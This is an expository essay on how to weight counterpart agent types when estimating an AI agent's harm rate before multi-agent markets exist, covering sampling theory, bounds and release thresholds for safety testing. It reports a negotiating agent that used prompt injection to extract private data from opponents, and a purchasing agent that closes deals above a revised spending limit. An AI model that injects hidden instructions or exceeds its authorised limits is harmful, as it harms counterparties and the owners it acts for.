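# Defining a representative population of counterpart agents before agent ecosystems exist

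## Testing an agent against partners that have not been deployed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through its tools and observe the outcome. Developers test agents before release, and the test for an agent that writes code or sorts documents can resemble the job fairly closely. An agent that bargains, trades or shares work with other organisations' agents is harder to test, because how often it does damage depends partly on the agents it meets, and many of those do not exist at the time of the test.

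A purchasing agent that a company plans to release next year to buy server hardware will negotiate with sellers' agents, most of which nobody has built yet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report to the Australian government, describes a hypothetical purchase of this kind. The buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, and the agent haggles with a seller's agent over a few days. Partway through, someone at the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

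Whether a test would catch this fault in the same purchasing agent depends on the seller's agent. If the seller's agent replies in seconds and settles within a minute, the deal closes before anyone can change the limit, and the fault stays hidden. If it stretches the bargaining over days, there is time for the limit to change, so the test could reveal the fault.

The purchasing agent is the *focal agent*, whose safety is under test. Each seller's agent is a *counterpart agent*, which the focal agent deals with and whose behaviour in deployment the tester cannot control. Counterparts that the tester treats as alike form a *counterpart type*, which covers the model, the software around it, its instructions and the interests it serves. The *panel* is the finite set of counterparts in the test. The tester also has to define the harm beforehand, which here is a commitment above the limit in force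 when the deal closes. The *harm rate* is the share of interactions that end in that harm.

### The harm rate as a weighted average

Number the counterpart types from 1 to n. The harm rate over the whole counterpart population is then

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ = Σ wᵢhᵢ

where hᵢ is the *conditional harm rate*, the rate against type i alone, and wᵢ is the *weight* of that type in the estimate. The weights add up to one. For H to describe deployment, each wᵢ has to match the share of the focal agent's encounters that type i will account for.

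A tester can estimate hᵢ for any available counterpart by running the negotiation many times and counting how often the harm occurs. Suppose it occurs in 2 of 1,000 runs with the quick seller's agent and 60 of 1,000 with the slow seller's. The 6% estimate for the slow seller has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, which 10,000 runs would reduce to about 0.24. More runs would not help determine the weights, because wᵢ is a claim about the world the agent will work in. With the same test results, H is 0.78% if slow sellers make up a tenth of encounters (0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 6%) and 3.1% if they make up half. A tester who takes a plain average over the panel still gives every member a weight of 1/n, and so assumes that the focal agent will meet them all equally often.

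Conditional rates vary with the partner in practice. *NestRL* (2026), a paper on agents that must cooperate with adaptive partners, reports a trial of a language-model agent in a task where the partners prepare recipes. The agent always succeeded with partners that did not adapt to it. With partners that adapted and could make every recipe, its average success rate was 89%, and it struggled once it had to work out which recipes a partner could make. A failed recipe does little harm, and the trial was small, at ten rounds of five episodes. Still, a panel of only non-adapting partners would have produced a failure rate of zero.

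The formula assumes that each encounter is with one counterpart of one type. Reid and colleagues stress that failures in multi-agent systems cannot be broken down into the failures of individual agents, so a purchasing agent that plays three sellers off against one another may do harm that no one-to-one test would reveal. The formula still works if i stands for a combination of sellers, but five types taken three at a time, with repeats allowed, make 35 combinations, and each needs its own conditional rate and weight.

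### Agents in use in 2026

To describe how agents were deployed in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. Inside companies, agents mostly helped staff with code, research and scheduling. Organisations had several agents each but rarely designed them to coordinate. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents for parts of a task. Agents that dealt with people outside the company had narrow tasks, either turning submitted documents into structured data or answering customers' questions from a handbook. Where such a system had several parts, often only one was active at a time. Consumers were less careful, because people who run general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, don't answer to a compliance department. Their agents were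 beginning to use company services.

This evidence base is modest. The acknowledgements thank ten people for the consultations, and the paper presents its findings as a description of an early market, with no forecast of how that market will develop.

Agent deployment is further along in purchasing than in most uses, but only on the buyer's side. Pactum's agents already negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets. In freight, HappyRobot's agents bargain over rates with carriers, who are also largely people. Years of such records would give good estimates of conditional harm rates against human sellers, but no estimates for sellers' agents.

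In December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude agents buy and sell real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями* reports 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. In September 2026, the company published a second experiment, in which agents swapped books on behalf of 201 employees. Claude models acted for both sides in every deal, so neither trial shows how a Claude agent fares with an agent that runs on a different model.

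Two reports from November describe conditions closer to those the purchasing agent will face. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a demonstration, with the hotel as a participant, in which a consumer's agent negotiates with the hotel's agent through an intermediary program that applies fixed rules. Pravda.ru's *Rússia e Índia fecham compra de insumos químicos* describes a purchase of fertiliser ingredients that an agent in India and an agent in Russia negotiated, with people only ratifying the result. If the report is accurate, this was a real purchase with agents on both sides. But it took place during a technology conference, with the bank Sber supplying the infrastructure, and the claim needs confirmation from a stronger source.

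### Three unknowns behind the weights

A tester who tries to assign the weights doesn't know which agents will exist, in what proportions the focal agent will meet them, or what their owners will tell them to pursue. Evidence about one of these is often little help in estimating the others.

Testers can partly predict which agents will exist. Reid and colleagues expect counterparts to draw on the same common commercial models, so a tester with access to those models already has one component of many future types, though later models are not yet available. The other components are more open-ended. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) uses two populations of agents that make and answer offers, one from a tournament and one from a hackathon. The tournament agents use different models with the same surrounding software. The hackathon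 agents all run on the same model but differ in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules, so a tester who listed types by model name would count them all as one type.

Shares depend on how often the purchasing agent encounters each type of counterpart, which the number of agents in existence predicts poorly. One agent that sells for a large distributor may account for more of the purchasing agent's dealings than a thousand small shops' agents together. Agents are also hard to count. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, as Reid and colleagues recount, so weighting by account would give very different shares from weighting by owner. Shares also change after the test, partly because the focal agent's own release changes the market. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent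 that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents and six months later competes with dozens, whose strategies have adapted in the meantime.

Counterpart agents also differ in what their owners want. Two copies of the same seller's agent are different types if one is told to get the highest price it can and the other is told to deal fairly as well. In Anthropic's book swap, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half were also to make sure that everyone left with a book. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while agents on Opus, Anthropic's stronger model, scored 0.12 higher than agents on the smaller Haiku.

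The experiment is weak evidence that a tester can concentrate on models and ignore instructions. The score measures what an agent won for its own user, not the harm it did to the other side, and colleagues who swap books have little reason to cheat each other. A much larger study, with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT, also found the opposite effect of tone, with warm agents consistently doing better than ruthless ones, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents there used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages to make the opposing agent hand over private information. Testers would not detect this risk from the average result of polite book swaps.

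Model developers have not settled how their agents should behave either. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*, that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should bargain. According to NDTV Profit's account of the story, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, the open questions include how often an agent should go back to its user for guidance and how it should judge the reliability of other AI systems without growing ever more suspicious of them. A decision on either question could change the behaviour of many counterparts at once, and a test panel assembled beforehand would not reflect that change.

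### What a tester can know at each tier

How much a tester can find out depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two agents in an interaction have in common.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. If the purchasing agent deals only with its own company's budget and warehouse agents, the tester knows their full design and can reproduce them in a test. The company also decides when the agents interact, so the tester can obtain the weights as well as the conditional rates.

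*Federated governance* covers several organisations whose agents meet under shared rules, as in an online marketplace. The operator can know which sellers have registered, and its terms can forbid some kinds of conduct, so the tester has fewer types of agent and a narrower range of goals to cover. But the buyer cannot inspect the design, configuration or internal state of a seller's agent. The tester has to build imitations, which may not behave like the originals, or get the other members to agree to joint tests.

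No one governs an *open environment* as a whole. A purchasing agent that looks for hardware on the public web faces an unbounded set of counterparts, and it may be unable to tell who owns a counterpart or whether it is an AI agent. Data from past encounters become outdated as the population changes. Reid and colleagues argue that evaluation in these environments must increasingly rely on an agent's capability (what it is able to do) rather than its propensity (what it tends to do in the conditions it will meet).

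A company picks its tier when it decides where to deploy, but it can misjudge which tier it has picked. A service agent built for human customers looks like singular governance until a customer sends an agent of their own. The system then includes a counterpart that the company does not control, and tests with human partners no longer cover that system. The company may not notice, since an undeclared agent can use the interface meant for people. Payment schemes such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, let merchants recognise purchases made by agents. They could supply some of the missing data on shares, but only for agents that pay that way.

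### Likely partners and the worst partner

A tester who wants the average harm rate over the partners an agent is likely to meet needs weights, and therefore a panel that is representative in some sense. Another tester may want to find the partner against which the agent does worst. That search needs no weights, because it looks for the largest hᵢ. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the true worst case is a ceiling on H whatever the mix turns out to be, but a search finds only the worst partner it has tried. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most security evaluations use a fixed attack, and defences typically do worse once the attacker can query the system and refine the attack. Reid and colleagues list a simulated distribution of counterparts among the controls for federated settings and testing against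 a capable adversary among those for open ones, which fits what a tester can know in each. The choice also depends on who picks the partner. Suppose a seller's agent injects prompts, does harm in 80% of its encounters and accounts for 1% of them. It adds 0.8 percentage points to the average, which a company that only wants to set money aside for losses may accept. If the seller can seek out the purchasing agent as often as it likes, the company has little reason to rely on the 1% share and needs to plan for the 80% harm rate. The worst case is a poor guide to ordinary losses, since two versions of an agent may both fail against the same hostile seller and still differ considerably in what they cost the company on a normal day.

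## What "representative" can mean when the population does not exist

A tester who wants an average harm rate needs a representative panel. Statisticians have argued since the 1890s about what makes a sample representative, and most settled on random sampling, which requires a population to draw from.

### Random sampling and the need for a frame

In the 1920s the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose which part of the 1921 census to keep, because the original sheets were going to be destroyed. They kept 29 of the country's 214 districts, picked so that their averages on seven known characteristics matched those of Italy as a whole. The sample matched the country well on those seven characteristics but often poorly on others. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used this case to argue against purposive selection, the practice of choosing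 a sample to resemble the population. Its accuracy depends on how the known characteristics relate to the unknown ones, which only an extensive enquiry could test.

Neyman proposed applying the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. A method is representative if the statistician can attach an interval to every sample it might produce, so that the intervals miss the true value at no more than a rate fixed in advance, whatever the population is like. Random sampling meets this condition, though any single random sample may still be unlike the population.

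Neyman needed a list to sample at random. For a survey of Polish workers, he had the national census, divided into 123,383 small districts, and the survey drew 1,621 of them at random. These districts served as a *sampling frame*, a list or procedure that gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. Langer (2010) quotes the American statisticians Hansen and Hauser, who wrote in 1945 that every element must have a chance of inclusion and that the chance must be known.

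The condition matters because a drawn member whose chance of selection was π counts for 1/π members in the estimate. If a tester draws 20 agents at random from a marketplace's 200 registered sellers' agents, each has a 0.1 chance of selection and stands for ten. A seller's agent that someone will build next year has a chance of zero, so its weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. Zhao (2020) points out in *Sample representation in the social sciences* that no later correction can make up for members who could never have entered the sample.

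The marketplace register is still useful for the agents it lists. But sampling from it gives an average over agents, while the harm rate is an average over encounters, so the tester would do better to draw from the marketplace's log of past negotiations. Either frame describes the market only up to the day of the draw. Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that nobody can collect data on the future.

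### Meanings that do not require a list

Random selection is only one of the things people mean by the word. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers in 1979 and 1980 on how writers use "representative sample". *Statistics and language* counts nine definitions across the four. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list six from the early papers:

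- praise for the data, with no argument behind it
- the absence of any force that favours some members over others
- a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion
- a typical or ideal member
- coverage of the population's variety
- a vague term that the writer goes on to define by describing how the sample was drawn.

Calling a sample "representative" only as praise supports no claim about the harm rate. The word can also mean that no selective forces shaped the sample, or that the sample is a miniature of the population. Neither meaning is available for future agents, because the first amounts to random sampling, which needs an existing population, and the second requires the population's true proportions. "Representative" can still mean that the sample covers the range of possible agents or that it contains typical cases. It can also be a vague term that a tester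 defines through an assumed process, the conditions of use or a stated scenario.

**Coverage.** A panel has coverage if it includes at least one counterpart from each part of the range of behaviour that matters. The tester lists the ways sellers' agents can differ, such as how fast they reply and whether they hide instructions in their messages, and finds or builds a counterpart for each combination. Six features with two values each already make 64 combinations. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measuring variety by Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in category i. With natural logarithms, ten counterparts spread evenly over five categories score 1.61. If six are in one category and the other four categories have one each, the score is 1.23. But the score does not fall when the panel lacks a kind of behaviour the tester never thought of, because that behaviour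 has no category.

With such a panel, a tester can report whether harm occurred under each listed behaviour. A plain average over the panel does not estimate H, because the tester chose the members for variety and ignored how common they are.

**Typical cases.** A typical counterpart lies near the centre of its group, and the other members' average distance from it shows how well it represents them. Choosing one requires a group that already exists, or good reason to think that future sellers' agents will cluster as present ones do. A typical case supports claims about ordinary encounters, which can be a poor guide to harm. In the earlier example, nine sellers in ten are quick, so the typical seller is quick and the harm rate against it is 0.2%, while the average over all sellers is 0.78%.

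People also tend to consider something typical if it fits their picture of the population. Chasalow and Levy recount how many readers took *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd, for a portrait of America. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible", but they chose one with a homogeneous, native-born population, which they themselves called unusual, and they left its Black residents out of their results. A tester who considers polite, well-documented commercial agents typical could make the same kind of mistake.

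Statisticians sometimes treat a population as a sample from an assumed process. On this view, next year's sellers' agents are one outcome of a process that could have produced others, and the *superpopulation* is the imagined collection of everything the process could produce. Giddings wrote in *The Pluralistic Field and the Sample* (1924) that every known aggregate is "only a sample of an infinite series". According to Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, statisticians were already arguing at a 1903 meeting in Berlin about whether a population is fixed or the product of chance.

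The tester writes the process down, including the probability that a vendor picks each model and each kind of instruction, and draws the panel from it. Every possible member then has a known chance of being drawn, so Neyman's intervals are valid again. They account for sampling error but not for mistakes in the assumed process. The tester can claim an expected harm rate *if* sellers' agents arise in this way.

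An expected rate can also differ from every rate that could occur. Suppose five vendors will each account for a fifth of encounters, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of building a slow seller. With the earlier conditional rates of 0.2% and 6%, the expected harm rate is 0.78%. There is a 59% chance that no vendor builds a slow seller and the rate is 0.2%, and a 33% chance that exactly one does and the rate is 1.36%. In the remaining 8% of cases, the rate is at least 2.52%. A company that reported only the 0.78% would hide most of the risk that comes from having few vendors.

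Zhao defends a related approach, developed mainly by the statistician Richard Royall, which uses the sampled members to predict the unsampled ones. A researcher whose sample is too wealthy can estimate how life expectancy rises with wealth and apply that relationship to the national average wealth. Similarly, if the harm rate is proportional to a negotiation's length, and the rate is 0.2% in a panel with two-hour negotiations, then the predicted rate for future negotiations averaging twenty hours is 2%. That prediction would be wrong if the harm occurs only in deals that run overnight, when somebody may revise the spending limit. Neyman raised the same objection to purposive selection, with a numerical example in which the errors grow as the relationship departs from a straight line. Zhao accepts the danger but replies that once a researcher has stated the assumptions, others can challenge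 them one at a time and look for evidence.

**A match to the conditions of use.** The psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues chose their subjects carefully but tested them in whatever situation suited the laboratory. He proposed *representative design*, which samples situations from the subject's normal surroundings. In one 1940s study, an experimenter stopped a student at irregular moments in her day and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at.

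Test deals for the purchasing agent therefore have to last as long as real ones, with the same stakes and the same chance that someone changes the limit partway. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) give a reason for this in *Position*. They describe an agent's behaviour as the product of the agent and its environment together, and cite a comparison in which learning algorithms changed rank between two versions of a task that looked equivalent.

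Testers can meet much of this requirement before the counterparts exist, because the company sets its own limits, deadlines and channels. They can then claim that a fault found in the test would probably appear in deployment if a similar counterpart turned up, but they still don't know how often one will. The strict version of the requirement, in which testers draw situations at random, again needs a sampling frame. Records of past purchases supply one only for conditions in which the company has already worked.

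A tester can also define the population by writing a scenario. One scenario might have 60% quick sellers, 30% slow sellers and 10% sellers that inject prompts, with the incentives of each written out. The scenario serves as a sampling frame, so the tester can sample from it at random, and a panel is representative of the scenario if its weights match the listed shares. The result is the harm rate that would follow if the scenario came true, but testing cannot show how likely the scenario is.

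### Measuring representation error when the target exists

Researchers who use language models to stand in for people face a similar selection problem, but they can measure how well they have done. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, look for a small set of agents that together behave like a known group. Each agent is a language model with a few of the group's tasks and answers in its prompt. The researchers turn the behaviour of every person and every agent into a list of numbers, and then compute the *representation gap* of a set of agents L:

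g(L) = (1/N) Σₕ minₗ dist(eₕ, eₗ)

N is the number of people, eₕ is the list for person h, and eₗ is the list for agent l. The formula averages each person's distance to the closest agent in the set.

One group was 50 school students who had answered 40 mathematics questions. The distance between a student and an agent was the number of questions that one answered correctly and the other didn't. Half the questions were used to build the agents and half to test them. With ten agents running on Phi-4, the best selection method left an average gap of 30% between a student and the nearest agent, or about six of the twenty test questions. The gap was 39%, or about eight questions, for a single agent run ten times. The improvement was smaller on some other models, such as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, where the gap fell from 35% to 31%.

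If nobody has built the sellers' agents yet, the tester has no eₕ to enter and does not know N, so they cannot compute the gap. They can instead measure the gap to today's sellers' agents, or to a population written into a scenario. Nguyen and colleagues did something close to the second in another experiment, on people who describe the emotions in paintings. They could not get data on individual annotators, so they prompted language models with different personalities to produce 100 synthetic ones and measured the gap to those. This gap measures how well the chosen agents match the synthetic annotators, but not whether either group resembles real people.

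Even with complete data, the estimated harm rate could be inaccurate when the gap is small. If distances run from 0 to 1, leaving out a hostile type that makes up 1% of the population adds at most 0.01 to the gap. But if the missing type is the prompt-injecting seller described earlier, the same omission could lower the estimated harm rate by 0.8 percentage points.

### What counts as one type

Before assigning any shares, the tester has to decide which counterparts to treat as alike. A seller's agent belongs with all agents on the same model, with all installations of the same product, and with the agents on that model that have orders to get the highest price. The harm rate may differ between these classes, and the data do not show which class is right. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference-class problem*. It also arises in insurance, where a person's chance of dying this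 year depends on whether the insurer classifies them by age, occupation or both.

If the tester knew the whole population, the choice of how broadly to define the classes would not affect H, because the rate for a broad class is the weighted average of the rates for the narrower classes inside it. In practice, the mix of agents inside each class can differ between the test and the population. Suppose a tester treats all agents on one model as a single type. Half of those in the panel have polite instructions and half have ruthless ones, and the harm rate is 0.5% against the polite agents and 4% against the ruthless ones. The type then gets a rate of 2.25%, because the tester has unknowingly given the two kinds of instruction equal weight. If nine in ten owners choose ruthless instructions, the true rate for the type is 3.65%.

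This is a reason to define types narrowly, as is the variety among the hackathon agents described earlier. But there is no natural place to stop. If every combination of model, software, instructions and owner is its own type, the tester will have few runs against each and no basis for predicting its share of the population.

Survey researchers have not found a neutral rule for choosing which characteristics to weight by either, even with populations that exist. Zhao compares three national mental health surveys. The American team reweighted its sample by seven characteristics, including race, education and region, the German team used four, including employment, and the Australian team did not reweight. Zhao finds that such teams give little reasoning for their choices. For a panel of agents, it seems reasonable to split a type only when the harm rate differs noticeably within it and the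 mix within it could change between test and deployment. Instructions meet both conditions, because they can affect the harm rate and an owner can rewrite them in a minute.

Grouping counterparts by their results would be a mistake. Cherep and colleagues describe two negotiators who win the same discount, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. A tester who sorted sellers' agents by final price would count two such agents as one type, even though perhaps only the one making threats would push the purchasing agent past its limit.

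### Counterparts that respond to the release

The mix of counterparts also depends on the focal agent itself. With r for the version released, the harm rate becomes

H(r) = Σ wᵢ(r) hᵢ(r)

and a test before release measures the conditional rates against counterparts that have not yet dealt with version r. Suppose the company releases the purchasing agent without fixing its fault. Sellers whose agents drag out negotiations then close some larger sales, and other sellers copy them. If slow sellers go from a tenth of encounters to half, the harm rate rises to 3.1%, even with both conditional rates unchanged. The conditional rates may rise as well, once sellers learn how long to wait.

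The size of this effect depends mostly on how much business the agent brings. Sellers have little reason to adapt to an agent that buys a few servers a year for one company, but they have good reason to adapt to one that a large developer supplies to thousands of companies. Feedback can also reduce harm, for instance if marketplaces ban the tactic in response to the first complaints.

Feedback complicates even a comparison between two versions of the same agent. Version A is the agent just described. Version B checks its limit again before it closes a deal, but another fault gives it a harm rate of 0.9% against both quick and slow sellers. On today's mix of sellers, A looks slightly safer, with a harm rate of 0.78%. After sellers adapt, A's rate rises to 3.1%, while B's stays at 0.9% because sellers gain nothing from delaying it. Each version has its own representative population, so testing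 both on a single panel with weights fixed at today's mix would have led to the wrong choice.

### Whether to drop the word

Given these obstacles, a tester might stop calling any panel representative. Zhao reports that some writers on statistics would abandon the concept of representation and speak only of random selection. Chasalow and Levy concluded from their research that the word "can rarely stand alone". They also quote an epidemiologist who accepts representativeness as an aim for opinion polls but calls it "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study" of causes.

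By the epidemiologist's distinction, the purchasing agent's failure to recheck its limit is a finding about a mechanism. A tester can establish it with one slow partner and fix the fault without knowing how common slow partners will be. Calling a panel "representative" can also give it more authority than the evidence supports. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a machine-learning conference in 2021 and found that ten claimed representativeness with no justification.

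The usual reply is that the company has to decide about release anyway, and its decision implies some weights even if nobody writes them down. Suppose the purchasing agent is worth releasing only if its harm rate, H, is below 2%. With the earlier rates for quick and slow sellers, H = 0.2% + 5.8% × w, where w is the share of encounters that involve slow sellers. H is below 2% only if w is below about 31%, so a company that releases the agent on these grounds is acting as though w will be below that level.

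This shows that a company that decides by the average must assume something about the shares of seller types, even if only a range. It does not provide evidence for that assumption. The company could instead require a rate below 2% against every type it tested, or release the agent to a few customers first and count which sellers they meet. The sceptics are therefore right to object to "representative" without qualification, but dropping the word does not remove the need to defend the weights. If a tester says that a panel is representative of a market with 10% slow sellers, others can dispute that claim. If the tester also reports the 31% threshold, they can see how wrong the 10% would have to be to change the decision.

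## How the weights on partner types change an estimated harm rate

How carefully a tester has to defend the weights depends on how far the estimate moves when they change. Take an example with fictional numbers. A company tests an agent that trades on its owner's behalf, and it counts as harm any deal that the owner did not authorise. The panel covers four counterpart types, with these conditional harm rates:

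- 1% against copies of the focal agent
- 4% against agents on other commercial models
- 10% against agents on cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run
- 40% against exploiters, meaning agents with orders to take advantage of others.

### One set of test results, three estimates

Assume for now that these rates are exact. The table applies three sets of weights to them.

| Mix | Copies | Other commercial | Open-weight | Exploiters | H |
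|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 50% | 35% | 13% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltered | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Exposed | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 9.4% |

For the central mix, the estimated harm rate is 0.50 × 1% + 0.35 × 4% + 0.13 × 10% + 0.02 × 40%, or 0.5 + 1.4 + 1.3 + 0.8 percentage points, which totals 4%. Exploiters make up one encounter in fifty but account for a fifth of the harm. The exposed mix has more than four times the harm rate of the sheltered mix, although the focal agent and the test results are the same. A plain average over the panel would give 13.75%, higher than all three estimates, because it treats exploiters as a quarter of all encounters.

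One type's share can rise only if another's falls, and moving a share δ from type j to type i changes H by δ(hᵢ − hⱼ). Moving one percentage point from copies to exploiters adds 0.01 × (40% − 1%) = 0.39 percentage points to H, while moving it from copies to other commercial agents adds 0.03. A tester with limited time should therefore take the most care in estimating the shares of types whose harm rates are far from the rest, even if those types are rare.

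The same formula gives a release threshold like the 31% calculated for the purchasing agent. If the company requires H to be below 5%, a shift of 2.6 percentage points from copies to exploiters (1.0 ÷ 0.39) reaches that limit from the central mix. The release therefore depends on whether exploiters will make up 2% or 4.6% of encounters, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which in a market that does not exist yet. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) computes a similar distance for rankings, the smallest change in the mix of groups that would reverse a comparison between two scoring methods by a meaningful margin.

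Some comparisons need no weights. The difference between the harm rates of two versions of an agent, A and B, is Σ wᵢ(hᵢᴬ − hᵢᴮ). If A has the lower rate against every type, A is safer under every possible mix of those types, as long as both versions face the same mix. This is true because the harm rate is a simple average over encounters, but it isn't true of every measure. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a wrong answer, above a randomly chosen negative one. The two cases can come from different groups, so the formula multiplies the groups' shares together. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty on four tasks, and found 66 pairs in which one method scored higher than the other within every task but lower under some mix of the tasks.

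### Sampling error and the allocation of tests

In practice the conditional rates are themselves estimates. If the tester runs nᵢ independent tests against type i and holds the weights fixed, the estimate Ĥ has variance

Var(Ĥ) = Σ wᵢ² hᵢ(1 − hᵢ) / nᵢ

and its standard error is the square root of that. With 100 tests per type and the central mix, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 2.2% to 5.8%. More than half of the variance comes from the other commercial agents. The exploiters' own rate is the least certain of the four, with a standard error of 4.9 points, but their weight of 2% reduces this to about 0.1 points in the total.

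If the company ran 10,000 tests per type, the standard error would fall to about 0.09 points, but the sheltered and exposed mixes would still give estimates 7.4 points apart. Uncertainty about the weights is an *identification problem*, which remains however large the sample gets and can be reduced only by better data or further assumptions. Statistical imprecision, in contrast, shrinks as the sample grows. Economists have drawn this distinction formally since 1949, and Manski (2026) describes it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

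The company can still choose how to divide its tests. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI outputs with human help, derives two common rules from one calculation. The task is to minimise a sum of terms aᵢ/nᵢ when the total number of tests is fixed. Setting the derivative for each nᵢ to the same constant gives nᵢ proportional to √aᵢ. If aᵢ is the type's contribution to the variance, wᵢ²hᵢ(1 − hᵢ), the result is

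nᵢ ∝ wᵢ √(hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))

which statisticians call Neyman allocation, after the same 1934 paper that argued against purposive selection. A type gets more tests if it is common or if its outcomes vary more. If the tester prefers a guarantee that holds whatever the conditional rates are, aᵢ becomes wᵢ² and the tests go to each type in proportion to its weight.

For 400 tests and the central mix, Neyman allocation assigns 119 to copies, 164 to other commercial agents, 93 to open-weight agents and 24 to exploiters. The standard error is 0.84 points, compared with 0.93 for proportional allocation and 0.94 for 100 tests per type. This small improvement depends on knowing the conditional rates beforehand. *TS-Neyman* (2026) addresses this by using the results so far to decide where the next tests go. A small pilot can mislead a tester who takes it at face value. Ten tests against copies would find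 no harm about 90% of the time, and the formula would then assign copies no further tests.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses the weights, which are the least certain numbers in the calculation. A tester who believed in the sheltered mix would run no tests against exploiters. The tester would then never find the 40% rate, and nobody could calculate the harm rate under the exposed mix. Even the allocation for the central mix is less precise than an equal split if the exposed mix is right, with a standard error of 1.7 points compared with 1.4. When people disagree about the weights, it therefore seems better to test every type often enough to estimate its own rate. Anyone can then apply other weights to the published rates without running new tests.

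### Bounds when only ranges are known

A tester who cannot defend exact weights may still be able to limit them. Partial identification, which Manski helped to found, is the study of what can be concluded when data and assumptions restrict a quantity to a range but don't fix its value. If the company knows only that the weights add up to one, H can be anywhere from the lowest conditional rate to the highest, which is 1% to 40% here. This range excludes a harm rate of 60%, as long as the panel includes every type, but it doesn't help much with a release decision.

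Ranges on the individual weights narrow the result. Suppose the company can defend these:

- copies: 20% to 70% of encounters
- other commercial agents: 25% to 40%
- open-weight agents: 2% to 40%
- exploiters: 0% to 10%.

Finding the highest possible H is a linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the limits are linear in the unknowns. This one can be solved by hand. Setting each type to its lower limit uses up 47% of encounters. The remaining 53 percentage points go to the types with the highest harm rates, with each type filled to its upper limit before the next gets any. Exploiters take 10 points, open-weight agents take 38 and other commercial agents take the last 5. The result is the exposed mix, where H is 9.4%, the highest these ranges allow. Filling in the opposite order gives the sheltered mix, where H is 2.0%, the lowest they allow.

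That calculation treats the conditional rates as exact. With 100 tests per type, a 95% margin at each end widens the range to about 0.3–12.2%.

The company can rerun the programme to see which evidence would lower the upper bound most. If the company could show that exploiters will make up at most 3% of encounters, rather than at most 10%, the upper bound would fall from 9.4% to 6.9%. Lowering the limit for open-weight agents from 40% to 20% would reduce it only to 7.9%.

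Another way to limit the weights is to start from a best guess and allow a fixed amount of error. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which compares models on preference data from several groups, lets the groups' shares vary within a set distance of a reference mix. The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, which equals the amount of weight moved. If up to five percentage points of weight can move from the central mix, H lies between 2.95% and 5.95%. H can rise further than it can fall because the central mix has only two points of exploiters to remove but plenty of copies to replace with exploiters.

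Either kind of limit has to come from outside the test. Movahhedrad and colleagues argue that a claim about deployment needs a set of mixes with an external justification, because choosing a convenient set after seeing the results changes the claim. If a company lowered the exploiters' limit until H fell below 5%, it would have no evidence for its conclusion, even though the calculation was correct.

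Some panels consist of records whose chances of being included are unknown. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) handles this case with a method from Aronow and Lee. The method assumes that the member most likely to enter the sample was at most γ times as likely to enter as the least likely member. In the paper's example, 847 students from the Aymara minority in Chile averaged 502 points on a national mathematics test. With γ = 9, the average if every Aymara student had taken the test would lie between 410 and 591.

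Suppose that customers volunteer records of their agents' encounters, and 4% of the records contain harm. If no encounter was more than twice as likely as another to reach the company, the true rate is between 2.0% and 7.7%. If that factor is nine, as in the Chilean example, the true rate is between 0.5% and 27%. Miratrix and colleagues narrow their interval to 426–578 by assuming that the scores are symmetric around their centre. They point out that assumptions about shape are harder to find when the outcome is yes or no, as it is for harm.

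### Counterpart types missing from the panel

The bounds so far assume that the panel includes every type the focal agent will meet. Let e be the share of encounters with types that are absent from it, P the panel estimate and u the unknown harm rate against the absent types. Then

H = (1 − e)P + e·u

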